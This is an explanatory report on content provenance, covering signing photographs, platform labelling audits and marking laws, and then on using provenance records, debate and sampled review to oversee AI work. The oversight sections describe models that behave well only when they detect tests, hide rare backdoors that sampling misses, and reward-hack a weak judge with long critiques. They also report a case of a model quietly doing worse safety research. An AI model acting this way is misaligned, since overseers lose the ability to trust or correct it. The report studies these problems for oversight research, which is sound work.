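| 90% | 9% | 53% | 91% |
| 99% | 50% | 92% | 99% |

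Unless fakes are very common, most of the benefit comes from the last genuine items to be signed. When 10% of items are fakes, signing the first half of genuine items raises the chance that an unsigned item is fake by only eight percentage points, while going from 90% to 99% signed raises it by 39. An unsigned item is more likely to be fake than genuine only when fakes outnumber unsigned genuine items, which requires 89% of genuine items to be signed if 10% of all items are fakes, and 99% if 1% are. For a checker to be 95% sure that an unsigned item is fake, 99.4% of genuine items must be signed at the 10% fake rate and 99.95% at the 1% rate.

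Only signatures that reach the checker count towards a. If cameras sign 95% of genuine photographs but platforms strip half of the records, a is 47.5%, and an unsigned photograph still has only a 17% chance of being fake. If a platform strips every record, its users learn nothing from signatures, however many cameras sign.

Signatures can therefore prove that footage is genuine long before a missing signature can expose a fake. Similarly, the Japanese journalist 小寺 (2026) writes in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* that people first hoped the Content Credentials standard would expose fakes, but its role is shifting towards proving that real footage is genuine.

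### When fakes have valid signatures

Some forgers will steal a key or find a flaw like the one in Nikon's camera. If a share s of fakes have valid signatures, the chance that a signed item is fake is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × a).

The table assumes that 10% of all items are fakes.

| Genuine items with signatures | Chance that a signed item is fake, if 1% of fakes have signatures | The same, if 10% of fakes have signatures |
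|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 53% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

A signature is evidence of authenticity only if it is more common among genuine items than among fakes. If 1% of genuine photographs and 10% of fakes are signed, a signed photograph is more likely to be fake than an unsigned one. A new signing system is easy to discredit because few genuine items are signed at first, so a few forgers can produce a large share of the signed items.

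As more genuine photographs are signed, fakes make up a smaller share of the signed ones, but forgers also have more reason to sign their fakes. Once people distrust unsigned photographs, a forger will pay more for a working signature. Even if 90% of genuine photographs were signed and only 1% of fakes were, a million photographs would include 1,000 signed fakes, and people would probably examine those less carefully than unsigned ones.

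### Where one organisation controls the channel

Worldwide adoption matters much less to an organisation that can decide how items reach it. An insurer could require customers to photograph damage with its own app, which signs each picture. Nearly every honest claim would then arrive with a signature, even if hardly any other photographs had one. The insurer could have a person check the few unsigned pictures. It would still have to watch for customers who use the app to photograph an image of a damaged car on a screen.

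A newsroom can reject unsigned photos from its own photographers, and a bank can tell customers to trust only messages inside its app. Courts have less control. A court could refuse unsigned police footage, but it can't choose the phone that a bystander used to film an arrest.

Nobody has this control over the open internet. If a platform hid every unsigned photograph when adoption was 50%, it would hide half of the genuine ones.

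### The volume at which signing beats detection

Because signing costs far more to set up than to use, it beats detection only above a certain volume. If setting it up costs F, a detector costs d per check and a signature check costs c, the two cost the same after

F / (d − c)

checks.

Suppose a newsroom spends $5,000 to equip its photographers to sign their pictures. The detector AI or Not charges about 1.5 cents to check an image, while checking a signature costs almost nothing, so signing pays for itself after about 330,000 checks, or three years at 300 pictures a day. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine pictures and each false alarm takes an hour of work at $50, false alarms add about 50 cents to each check, and signing pays for itself after about 9,700 checks, or roughly a month. If each signature instead replaces a four-hour investigation that costs $200, signing pays for itself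 after 25 checks.

The volume rises when few items have signatures, because the checker still has to run the detector on all the others. With a share a signed, the formula becomes

F / (a × (d − c)).

At 1% adoption, the newsroom would need 33 million checks instead of 330,000.

The organisation that pays for signing may not be the one that saves money. If a camera company spends $5 million on it, avoiding 25,000 four-hour investigations would save as much. But newsrooms around the world would get those savings, and the company would earn something back only if photographers paid more for its cameras. Signing can therefore spread slowly even if it saves more than it costs overall.

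### Adoption in late 2026

#### Phones and cameras

In September 2026, Apple (2026) introduced Reference Image, which signs photographs taken with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The camera's sensor signs the raw data before other software can change it. Apple's servers can later turn that data into a viewable picture and sign it too. The phone also collects signed timestamps from Apple before and after the shot, so a checker can tell when the picture was taken.

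This is a strong design, but few photographs will be signed this way in the near future. Only two models offer the mode, and the photographer has to switch it on before taking the picture. If one phone in 20 had the mode and owners used it for one picture in 100, 0.05% of phone photographs would be signed. The share could be much higher among pictures that matter as evidence, since people who expect a dispute have a reason to switch the mode on.

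InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that software developers questioned what the signature proves, because someone could photograph a screen. Apple also runs a private AI check on the sensor data to catch fraud. Gregory's *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether this check looks for pictures of screens. Specialised camera apps have long looked for them.

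Google has built Content Credentials into the camera on its Pixel phones, and Nikon and Sony belong to the coalition behind the standard. Apple chose its own system, arguing that a failure anywhere in a chain of signed edits can go unnoticed. Checkers will have to support at least two systems. In September, iPhone owners could compare an edited photograph with the signed one on their phones, but Apple had promised but not yet released viewers for other software. A newsroom that can't read a signature has to treat the picture as unsigned.

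#### AI services and platforms

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test from October 2025. Reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it on eight large platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to open, and the disclosure didn't mention AI.

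The publication Indicator, which investigates digital deception, has run larger tests of whether platforms label AI content. In its first audit, also in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit, in March 2026, for which a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

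| Platform | Share of AI items labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Not every failure was the platforms' fault, since Meta didn't seem to add Content Credentials to output from meta.ai, although it sits on the steering committee of the coalition that publishes the standard. Labelling could work well when the AI company marked its output. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models.

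These rates determine how much a user can infer from a missing label. Suppose 30% of the pictures in a feed are AI-generated. At LinkedIn's rate, an unlabelled picture would have about a 12% chance of being AI-generated. At Instagram's rate, the chance would be 27%, only slightly below the 30% for the feed as a whole.

Indicator's audits cover AI content that nobody was trying to hide, so deliberate fakes would probably escape labels more often. The audits also don't measure whether platforms keep the signatures on camera photographs, which the adoption formula requires. The Post's test comes closer because it checked for the record itself, but it used one AI video and is more than a year old.

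YouTube now labels videos with significant AI use even if the creator doesn't disclose it, and puts the label above the description or, on short videos, over the picture, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*. Creators can dispute a label unless the video came from certain Google tools or its Content Credentials show that AI made all of it. TikTok joined the C2PA coalition's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). It has labelled more than three billion videos, but that number doesn't measure how many it missed.

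People who want to check a file themselves have a similar problem. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one.

### Marking laws

The European Union, California and China all now require AI companies to mark their output.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), this has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, and older systems had until 2 December to comply. A separate duty, in force since August, covers labels that people can see. Anyone who publishes deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, must label them clearly, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code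 of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code of practice is voluntary.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效* (2026), puts the maximum fine for breaking the EU AI Act's content-marking duty at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Tools that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the material are exempt. The EU is still working on common technical standards for marking and detection, so companies don't yet have a settled way to meet the duty in every case.

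California's AI Transparency Act applies to AI services with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure into images, video and sound, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, it also requires large platforms to show users the provenance information that comes with a file. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let buyers record such information in what they capture.

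China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must add both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users whether an item is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being AI-generated, depending on the evidence. A user can ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label, but the service must then keep a record of the request.

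Most of these duties cover AI output, so they do little to increase the share of genuine photographs that are signed. California's rules for platforms and cameras are the main exceptions. If platforms keep and display the records, and new phones sign by default, adoption could rise quickly in one large market, though people would keep using old phones for years.

Marking laws also do little to constrain a forger who runs an open-weight model and removes any code that adds a mark. In Ferrara's view, catching some fakes would still leave a provenance gap, because institutions that make important decisions need a reliable record for the items they accept.

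### Will buyers pay more for provenance?

Catalini and colleagues predict that they will. If π is 1 for work with a credible record of origin and 0 for work without one, their claim about price is

P(π = 1) > P(π = 0).

Their two reasons are that the record makes the work cheaper to verify, so buyers can afford to check more of it, and that it lowers the loss buyers expect from unchecked work. They think sellers will be able to charge for descriptions such as "human-made" and "human-approved" because these will be costly to fake.

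Their model predicts the inequality but does not estimate the size of the premium. For a photograph, the cost of checking it another way limits the premium. A magazine that would otherwise spend $25 on checking a picture should pay up to about $25 more for one with a signature it trusts. If a better tool cuts the cost of checking to $1, the premium falls too.

If nearly every photographer supplies signed pictures, competition should stop them from charging extra for signatures, and buyers may pay less for unsigned pictures. Photographers would then have to buy signing equipment just to keep the income they had before.

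A premium for human work could last longer, because some buyers care who made an object even when they can't see any difference. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) review several experiments in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*. A "handmade" label raised the perceived value of goods, and people valued identical artworks more highly when the label named a human author. In auctions by Mandel and Imas, where participants had a financial reason to bid what they thought a work was worth, even a little AI involvement disproportionately lowered the value of art.

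These experiments measure people's reactions to a label, not a lasting market price. McGurk and Khachaturov cite Cara, a portfolio site that bans AI-generated work, as a sign that the market is dividing, but they acknowledge that it doesn't yet show a durable premium. The auction result also gives sellers a reason to hide minor AI use. An artist who records that AI removed a speck of dust might lose much more than the edit was worth.

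"Human-made" is also harder to certify than "taken by this camera". A camera can sign what reaches its sensor, but a word processor can't detect whether the person typing is copying from a chatbot. A high premium for human-made work would give people a financial incentive to copy.

### How labels change what people believe

Dilrukshi Gamage and Arosha Bandara found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake, according to The Washington Post.

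Fuller records can do harm as well as good. In a 2023 experiment, Kevin Feng and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a simulated social media feed with provenance information. The information made participants doubt deceptive media, especially when it showed that somebody had combined several images. But when it was incomplete or invalid, some participants disbelieved honest media too. If a platform damages a genuine photograph's record, people could therefore trust the photograph less than if the camera had never signed it.

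Viewers can also misread an accurate label. "AI-generated" describes where a picture came from, but people may take it to mean that the event didn't happen. They may make the opposite mistake with a signature and think it confirms the caption too. Indicator lists users' trouble interpreting AI labels among the system's problems, along with people dismissing real images as synthetic.

Some platforms penalize AI content, so labeling errors do more harm. According to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*, Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed in August. A creator whose real footage is mislabeled as AI could lose an audience, and one who does use AI has a reason to remove the mark.

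### Privacy and exclusion

Apple puts the same signature on every finished picture, so that an outsider can't tell whether two of them came from one phone. It does this to protect photographers who work in dangerous conditions. Apple can still revoke fraudulent pictures without revealing who took them. Gregory, who leads the human rights organisation WITNESS, welcomes a system that lets people trust a picture without knowing who took it. WITNESS and its partners began building their own tools for trustworthy photographs and video about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake.

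To get this protection, photographers have to rely on Apple's servers to prepare the signed picture without exposing it. Developers quoted by InfoQ objected to this dependence. A witness who doesn't trust a large American company, or can't safely contact its servers, may prefer to leave the mode off.

People without new phones have no such choice. Suppose one region produces 90% of the world's genuine photographs and signs 99% of them, while a poorer region produces the other 10% and signs 20%. About 91% of genuine photographs worldwide are then signed, enough for many editors to start suspecting unsigned ones. But about 90% of the unsigned genuine photographs come from the poorer region. An editor who rejected everything unsigned would lose 1% of the first region's genuine photographs and 80% of the second's.

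Free software can narrow that gap. ProofMode, which grew out of WITNESS's early work, doesn't need a special sensor, although a signature from an ordinary app protects less against tampering than one from the sensor. McGurk and Khachaturov argue that governments should treat proof of human work as infrastructure for workers, who should be able to take their records from one employer or platform to another. Otherwise, a premium for provenance would go mainly to people who can already afford to prove where their work came from.

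## Whether records of origin can make AI work cheaper to oversee

When a company uses AI to write software, reviewing the code can cost far more than writing it. The small code change priced earlier costs at most 24 cents to write. If a programmer paid $50 an hour spends an hour reviewing each one, 10,000 such changes cost up to $2,400 to write and $500,000 to review.

Some work is also too long or too difficult for people to judge reliably. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of an AI model that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, so experts would have to read every line of a long document to grade one attempt. Researchers call the supervision of such work "scalable oversight".

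Records of origin could reduce the number of pieces of work that people have to check, while the debate proposal reduces how much a person has to check within each piece.

### How debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

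*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shows how a debate between AIs could work for code. One AI writes a large change, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a shared library. The first cites the library's documentation, but the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version the company runs, without reading the rest of the code.

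A dispute can shrink quickly this way. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, so Alice has to state how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob, her opponent, points to a wrong one. Alice then does the same for the two halves of that range. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

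The debate method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues call central and offered as a hypothesis to test. In their small experiment, two programs argued about which handwritten digit a picture showed by revealing one pixel at a time to an image classifier. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

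#### What the judge has to read

The 2018 theory assumed that an honest debater had unlimited computing power. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the work is, so a person might read only a few sentences of a contract, whether it has ten pages or a thousand. But the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in enough detail that a very patient person could check every step.

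Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the judge's work in bits, the ones and zeros of a computer. If a computation has s elementary steps, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits. For about a million steps, that is 23. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob uses 20 bits to identify the one he disputes. The judge reads Alice's result for that step and its two inputs, which takes three more bits. A computation a thousand times longer adds only ten.

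Bits don't convert directly into working hours. Each step in this proof is a trivial operation on two bits, while a judge may need an afternoon to decide whether a contract clause is fair. The count also leaves out the million results that Alice has to write down, although computing time is much cheaper than a lawyer's time.

#### Arguments that hide their flaw

A dishonest debater can divide a simple claim into many difficult ones, so that the opponent can't find the false one even when both sides know there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in early experiments with human debaters.

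The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate changes the rules to address this problem. The prover divides the claim into smaller claims, and the estimator only assigns each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a wrong probability and argue that it should be higher or lower. If the prover's code has a flaw that neither side can locate, the estimator can assign low probabilities throughout, and the prover cannot reliably show that any of them is unreasonable.

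These rules also reject some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent claims to be true. If each is certain, so is the conclusion, but if each has a 99% chance, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. The protocol can't reliably accept an argument that is this sensitive to small changes, so a prover has to find a sturdier one. For code, that might mean supplying many overlapping tests. (An early version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the co-authors found and fixed.)

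### What experiments with debate have found

Debate helps human judges, but they still make many mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The share who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after they read two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about it. When a single AI argued for one answer, which could be the wrong one, accuracy did not improve.

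Weaker AI judges benefited less consistently. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with GPT-5.2 as the judge but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, although that fall could be due to chance. Both models already knew far more about the topics than the human participants did, so debate could help them less.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. The researchers tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. In each pair, the stronger model solved a problem and criticised the solution, and the weaker one judged it. Debate helped in three pairs. In those, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted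 fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a company could test both conditions cheaply before relying on debate. It could also keep the debates short, since the critic's opening statement produced almost all the gain.

Debate may matter more during training, when a model can learn to exploit its judge's errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge's grades rose while the answers got worse, but adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the training used the correct answers.

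This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias toward long text. It wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate.

### When the overseen system is much stronger

Oversight tends to fail more often as the gap in ability grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with four games between AI models, each of which sets an overseer against an opponent that tries to get past it. They used Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. If the overseer has a rating of G in a game and its opponent has H, the overseer's chance of winning is

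1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

They then fitted lines relating skill in each game to a model's general ability, as measured by a separate set of Elo ratings. The table shows the estimated chance of success when the overseen system is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two AIs argue | 51.7% |
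| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Success rates generally fall as the gap widens. Debate looks best mainly because its rate levels off at about 50%, which a judge could achieve by tossing a coin.

The estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller gaps between models make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is only 51%.

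In Mafia, greater general ability improved detection more than deception, but in the code game it helped attackers more than overseers. More of the stronger attackers' backdoors worked, but they were no better hidden. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and they deceived because they were instructed to. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for a real company, though they support the general worry that a fixed overseer falls behind.

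The later training experiment was more encouraging. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this. Overseers may partly compensate for a weaker judge by making each debate longer, at least in mathematics.

### Recording how AI did the work

A record of origin can show which model did the work, what instructions and tools it used, and who authorised the work, whereas debate is a way to examine the work itself.

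#### Logs and identifiers

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running programs or sending email. That software can log each action. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, much as a signed photograph includes a hash of its pixels. If someone later changes entry 50, it no longer matches the hash stored in entry 51, which reveals the tampering.

Such logs need little computing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes one with a target of adding less than a millisecond per event, and *Right to History* (2026) cites a system in which a protected log added about 4% overhead. The logs also stay easy to check as they grow. *Right to History* cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needs only three kilobytes of proof.

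A chain of hashes can't reveal an action that the software never logged, and *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Hearsay* (2026) proposes a second log, kept outside the agent's software, of every request to the model and every reply. A program compares the two logs to find items that the agent's software left out, which appear only in the outside log, and items that it invented or altered, which appear only in the agent's own record. The outside log still proves only what the model wrote, which may include a false claim that it ran a test.

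Identifiers let auditors match entries in different logs. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log records that somebody confirmed one email in a chat window, and the mail server's log records that it was sent. But the firm's policy requires prior approval for that recipient and that attachment on a separate authorisation server, which has no such approval. If that server's log is complete, this one email disproves the claim. To prove the claim for March, the firm would have to match every email in the mail server's log to an approval.

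*Mandato* (2026) describes a system that records which signed permission covered each of an AI agent's actions. An auditor can check this log without trusting the company that runs the agent.

An identifier also has to change when the agent does. A label such as "coding assistant" doesn't identify the agent if the company can replace the model behind it. Zhao asks for the versions of the model, its tools and its controls. These add only a few bytes to each entry, so most of the cost probably comes from keeping the list accurate.

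The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a company could comply and still be unable to prove that people approved its agent's emails.

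#### Attested test runs

When a developer announces that its model passed a safety test, outsiders usually can't tell whether it ran that test on that model. An attestation can show that it did if the test runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that even the computer's operating system can't read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor calculates a hash of the code and data loaded there and signs a report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Anyone who relies on the report has to trust that manufacturer and the design of its chip.

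*EnclaveX* (2026) reports that attesting a protected processor and an H200 GPU together takes about 1.18 seconds. That figure excludes any slowdown from running the model on protected hardware, which can be large. *Attestable Audits* (2025) reports that safety tests of a small Llama model in protected areas without a GPU cost 21.7 times as much as on an ordinary GPU and ran 100 times slower. Protected GPUs should remove much of that penalty.

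#### Proofs that a stated model produced an output

A customer who pays for a large model can't easily tell whether the seller used a smaller one. A cryptographic proof can show which model produced a reply, and the customer doesn't have to rely on a chip maker. Until recently, such proofs took too long for most uses. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a seven-billion-parameter model.

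*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a much faster system. It can prove a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model more than four times as large, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Proving a run takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but this proof costs only 6.4 cents at public GPU prices and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

Sable proves the output of a modified model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding can differ between computers. The modified model's first choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time on a standard set of texts. A seller would therefore have to serve the modified version, although on two other Qwen models the modification lowered scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests by less than two percentage points. The proofs also leak information about the model's weights, so companies that keep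 their weights secret can't use them.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and produces much smaller proofs. But Solberg notes that each proof covers only one token by default, and that if someone cuts a reply short, it still passes verification as a shorter reply.

Lighter methods add very little time. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit the seller to a whole computation, then reveals only the values along a path through the network. Checking one part can miss a change elsewhere, so a customer would need several checks to catch a small substitution. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its method adds 0.97% to a ten-second run for the seller and 0.12% for the checker.

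The table shows the estimated cost of some of these records for 10,000 pieces of work. The estimates assume 200 logged events per piece, runs of 4,096 tokens, and the computing prices used earlier, which were $3 an hour for a GPU and five cents an hour for a processor thread.

| Record | What it can show | Cost for 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Hash-chained log | Nobody has altered the logged events | About 3 cents |
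| One attestation per item | A known program ran on a protected chip | About $10 |
| One full proof per item, with Sable | A particular open-weight model produced the output | $640 |

The estimates leave out the fixed cost of building each system and any slowdown on protected chips. Even so, the proofs cost about an eighth of one percent of the $500,000 needed for a full human review.

### Reviewing a sample

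Suppose one recorded process, with the same model, instructions and tools throughout, produces 10,000 code changes. The company reviews a random sample of them. If a share d of the changes are defective, the chance that n reviews include at least one defective change is about

1 − (1 − d)^n.

If 1% of the items are defective, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one defective item. Reviewing that sample costs $14,950, about 3% of the cost of reviewing everything.

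If the reviewers find nothing wrong, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the changes are defective. That could still leave up to about 97 defects in the 9,701 unreviewed changes. Reviewing those changes would cost about $485,000, which would be worth the money only if each defect would cause more than about $5,000 in damage.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every defect they meet. If they notice only four in five, the company needs 373 reviews, for $18,650.

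The number of reviews hardly depends on the size of the batch. The same 299 would support the same conclusion about a million changes, for about 1.5 cents a change. Review then behaves like a fixed cost. (The remaining defects still grow with the batch, and 1% of a million is 10,000.)

#### What the records contribute

A random sample supports a conclusion about a finished batch even if nobody knows who made the batch. But the company also has to know that the changes it installs are the same ones it sampled from. Signed hashes of the changes, recorded before the sample is drawn, show that nobody has added or replaced any since.

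With records, the company can also apply the result to later work. If the same process makes another 10,000 changes next week, and the logs show the same model, instructions and tools, the first sample is evidence about the new batch too. Spread over both batches, the reviews cost 75 cents a change instead of $1.50. Without records, the company couldn't rule out that a cheaper model made the second batch, so it would have to review a new sample.

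Records are even more useful when the sample turns up a problem. Suppose 9,500 changes came from one model and had no defects, while 500 came from another and a fifth of them were defective. A sample of 299 would contain about 15 changes from the second model, three of them defective. If the records show which model made each change, the company can see that all three defective changes came from the second model and review its 500 changes for $25,000. Otherwise, it has to accept the batch with its defects or pay about $485,000 to review the rest of the changes.

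### Where sampling breaks down

#### Rare disasters

Reviewing a sample is very unlikely to catch a single disastrous change. If one change in the 10,000 would delete a customer database, 299 reviews have a 3% chance of including it. Raising that to 95% would require 9,500 reviews and cost $475,000, almost as much as reviewing everything.

Companies can reduce this risk by reviewing all of the most dangerous work and sampling the rest. Logs can help identify the dangerous work. For example, a rule could require review whenever the logs show that an agent used a production password or switched off a test. If 200 changes meet the rule, reviewing all of them adds $10,000 to the cost. This protects only against dangers that somebody thought to include in the rule.

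#### A process that changes

A sample of last month's work is weak evidence about this month's if the process has changed. Version records show when the model has changed, but the company then has to pay to review a new sample. If the seller updates the model every week, 299 reviews per version cost about $777,000 a year. The company can avoid much of this cost by keeping the same version for longer, but it gives up any improvements in newer versions.

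A model's tasks can change even when its version doesn't. A model that fixed simple bugs well in June may do badly when the company assigns it work on the payment system in July. The log would still list the same model, instructions and tools, so somebody has to notice that the tasks are different and sample its work again.

#### A system that expects review

The most serious problem arises when a system behaves differently because it detects that people will check its work. If a model can detect a safety test and behaves well only during tests, an attestation would accurately record the test result, but the result would be misleading about how the model behaves at other times.

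Sampling real work is harder to evade. The company can let the model finish, record a hash of everything it produced, and only then draw the sample. The model can't predict which changes people will read, so it can't behave well on only those. But it could still make harmful changes so rarely that the sample would probably miss them. If a model puts a backdoor in one change out of 10,000, a random sample of 299 changes has a 97% chance of missing it, and even a reviewer who reads that change may not recognise the backdoor.

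### A perfect record of bad work

The main objection to using provenance for oversight is that a record of origin can be accurate even when the work is bad. A signature can prove which model wrote a program, when, and with whose permission, but the program may still be wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

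This objection holds for any single item. Unless the task allows a machine-checked proof, someone has to judge the work, whether or not it is signed.

The strongest reply is that records let people reuse a judgement of validity. If ten companies want to install the same code change, one can review it and sign a statement containing the file's hash. If the other nine trust the reviewer, they can each check the signature for a fraction of a cent instead of paying $50 for their own review. The sampling example likewise applies 299 reviews to 10,000 changes.

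Records could also make it possible to insure work that nobody has reviewed. Catalini and colleagues expect that being able to insure the results of AI work will become more valuable. Suppose a defect causes $1,000 of damage and a sample shows that fewer than 1% of changes are defective. The expected damage is then less than $10 per change, so insurance might cost much less than a $50 review. But the insurer needs records showing that each insured change came from the process it sampled. Otherwise, a customer could insure changes from a process with more defects.

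This reply works only if the original judgement was good. If reviewers can't recognise a subtle flaw, 299 clean reviews only extend their mistake to the whole batch. Debate could therefore be useful alongside provenance, because the company can put more effort into each change in the sample. If debate also cut the time per review from an hour to ten minutes, the sample would cost about $2,500 instead of $14,950.

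### Do AI checkers make the same mistakes?

AI checkers could review every change cheaply, but the mistakes they share would limit their value, even when several check the same work. Suppose seven AI judges are each wrong on 30% of questions. A majority vote is wrong on about 13% if their errors are independent, but still on 30% if they all fail on the same questions.

The results of Carro and colleagues look more like the second case. When they had groups of three to seven AI judges vote or discuss their answers, no method significantly improved accuracy, even as the groups grew. With human judges, a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. In groups of copies of one model, judges in the minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than judges with a wrong answer corrected it. Groups of different models showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that variety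 helps. But all the judges in a group read the same debate, so a misleading argument, rather than similar training, could have led them to the same mistake.

A second check can still be useful when the models involved share training. In all five pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge and the stronger model came from the same developer, and debate helped in three. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both author and critic. Its critiques kept the judge reliable for longer, even though author and critic presumably had the same blind spots. Apparently, a model rewarded for finding errors can find some that it would otherwise leave in its own work.

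These experiments used tasks with known answers, and nobody has shown how far the results apply to open-ended work such as research. However, a company can measure the problem in its own work. Suppose an AI checker examines all 10,000 changes at 24 cents each, for $2,400, and people then review a random sample of 299 changes that it passed. If they find no defects, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed changes contain a defect its reviewers would recognise, whether or not the two AI systems share blind spots. If they do find defects, the company can use the records to identify which author and which checker to replace.
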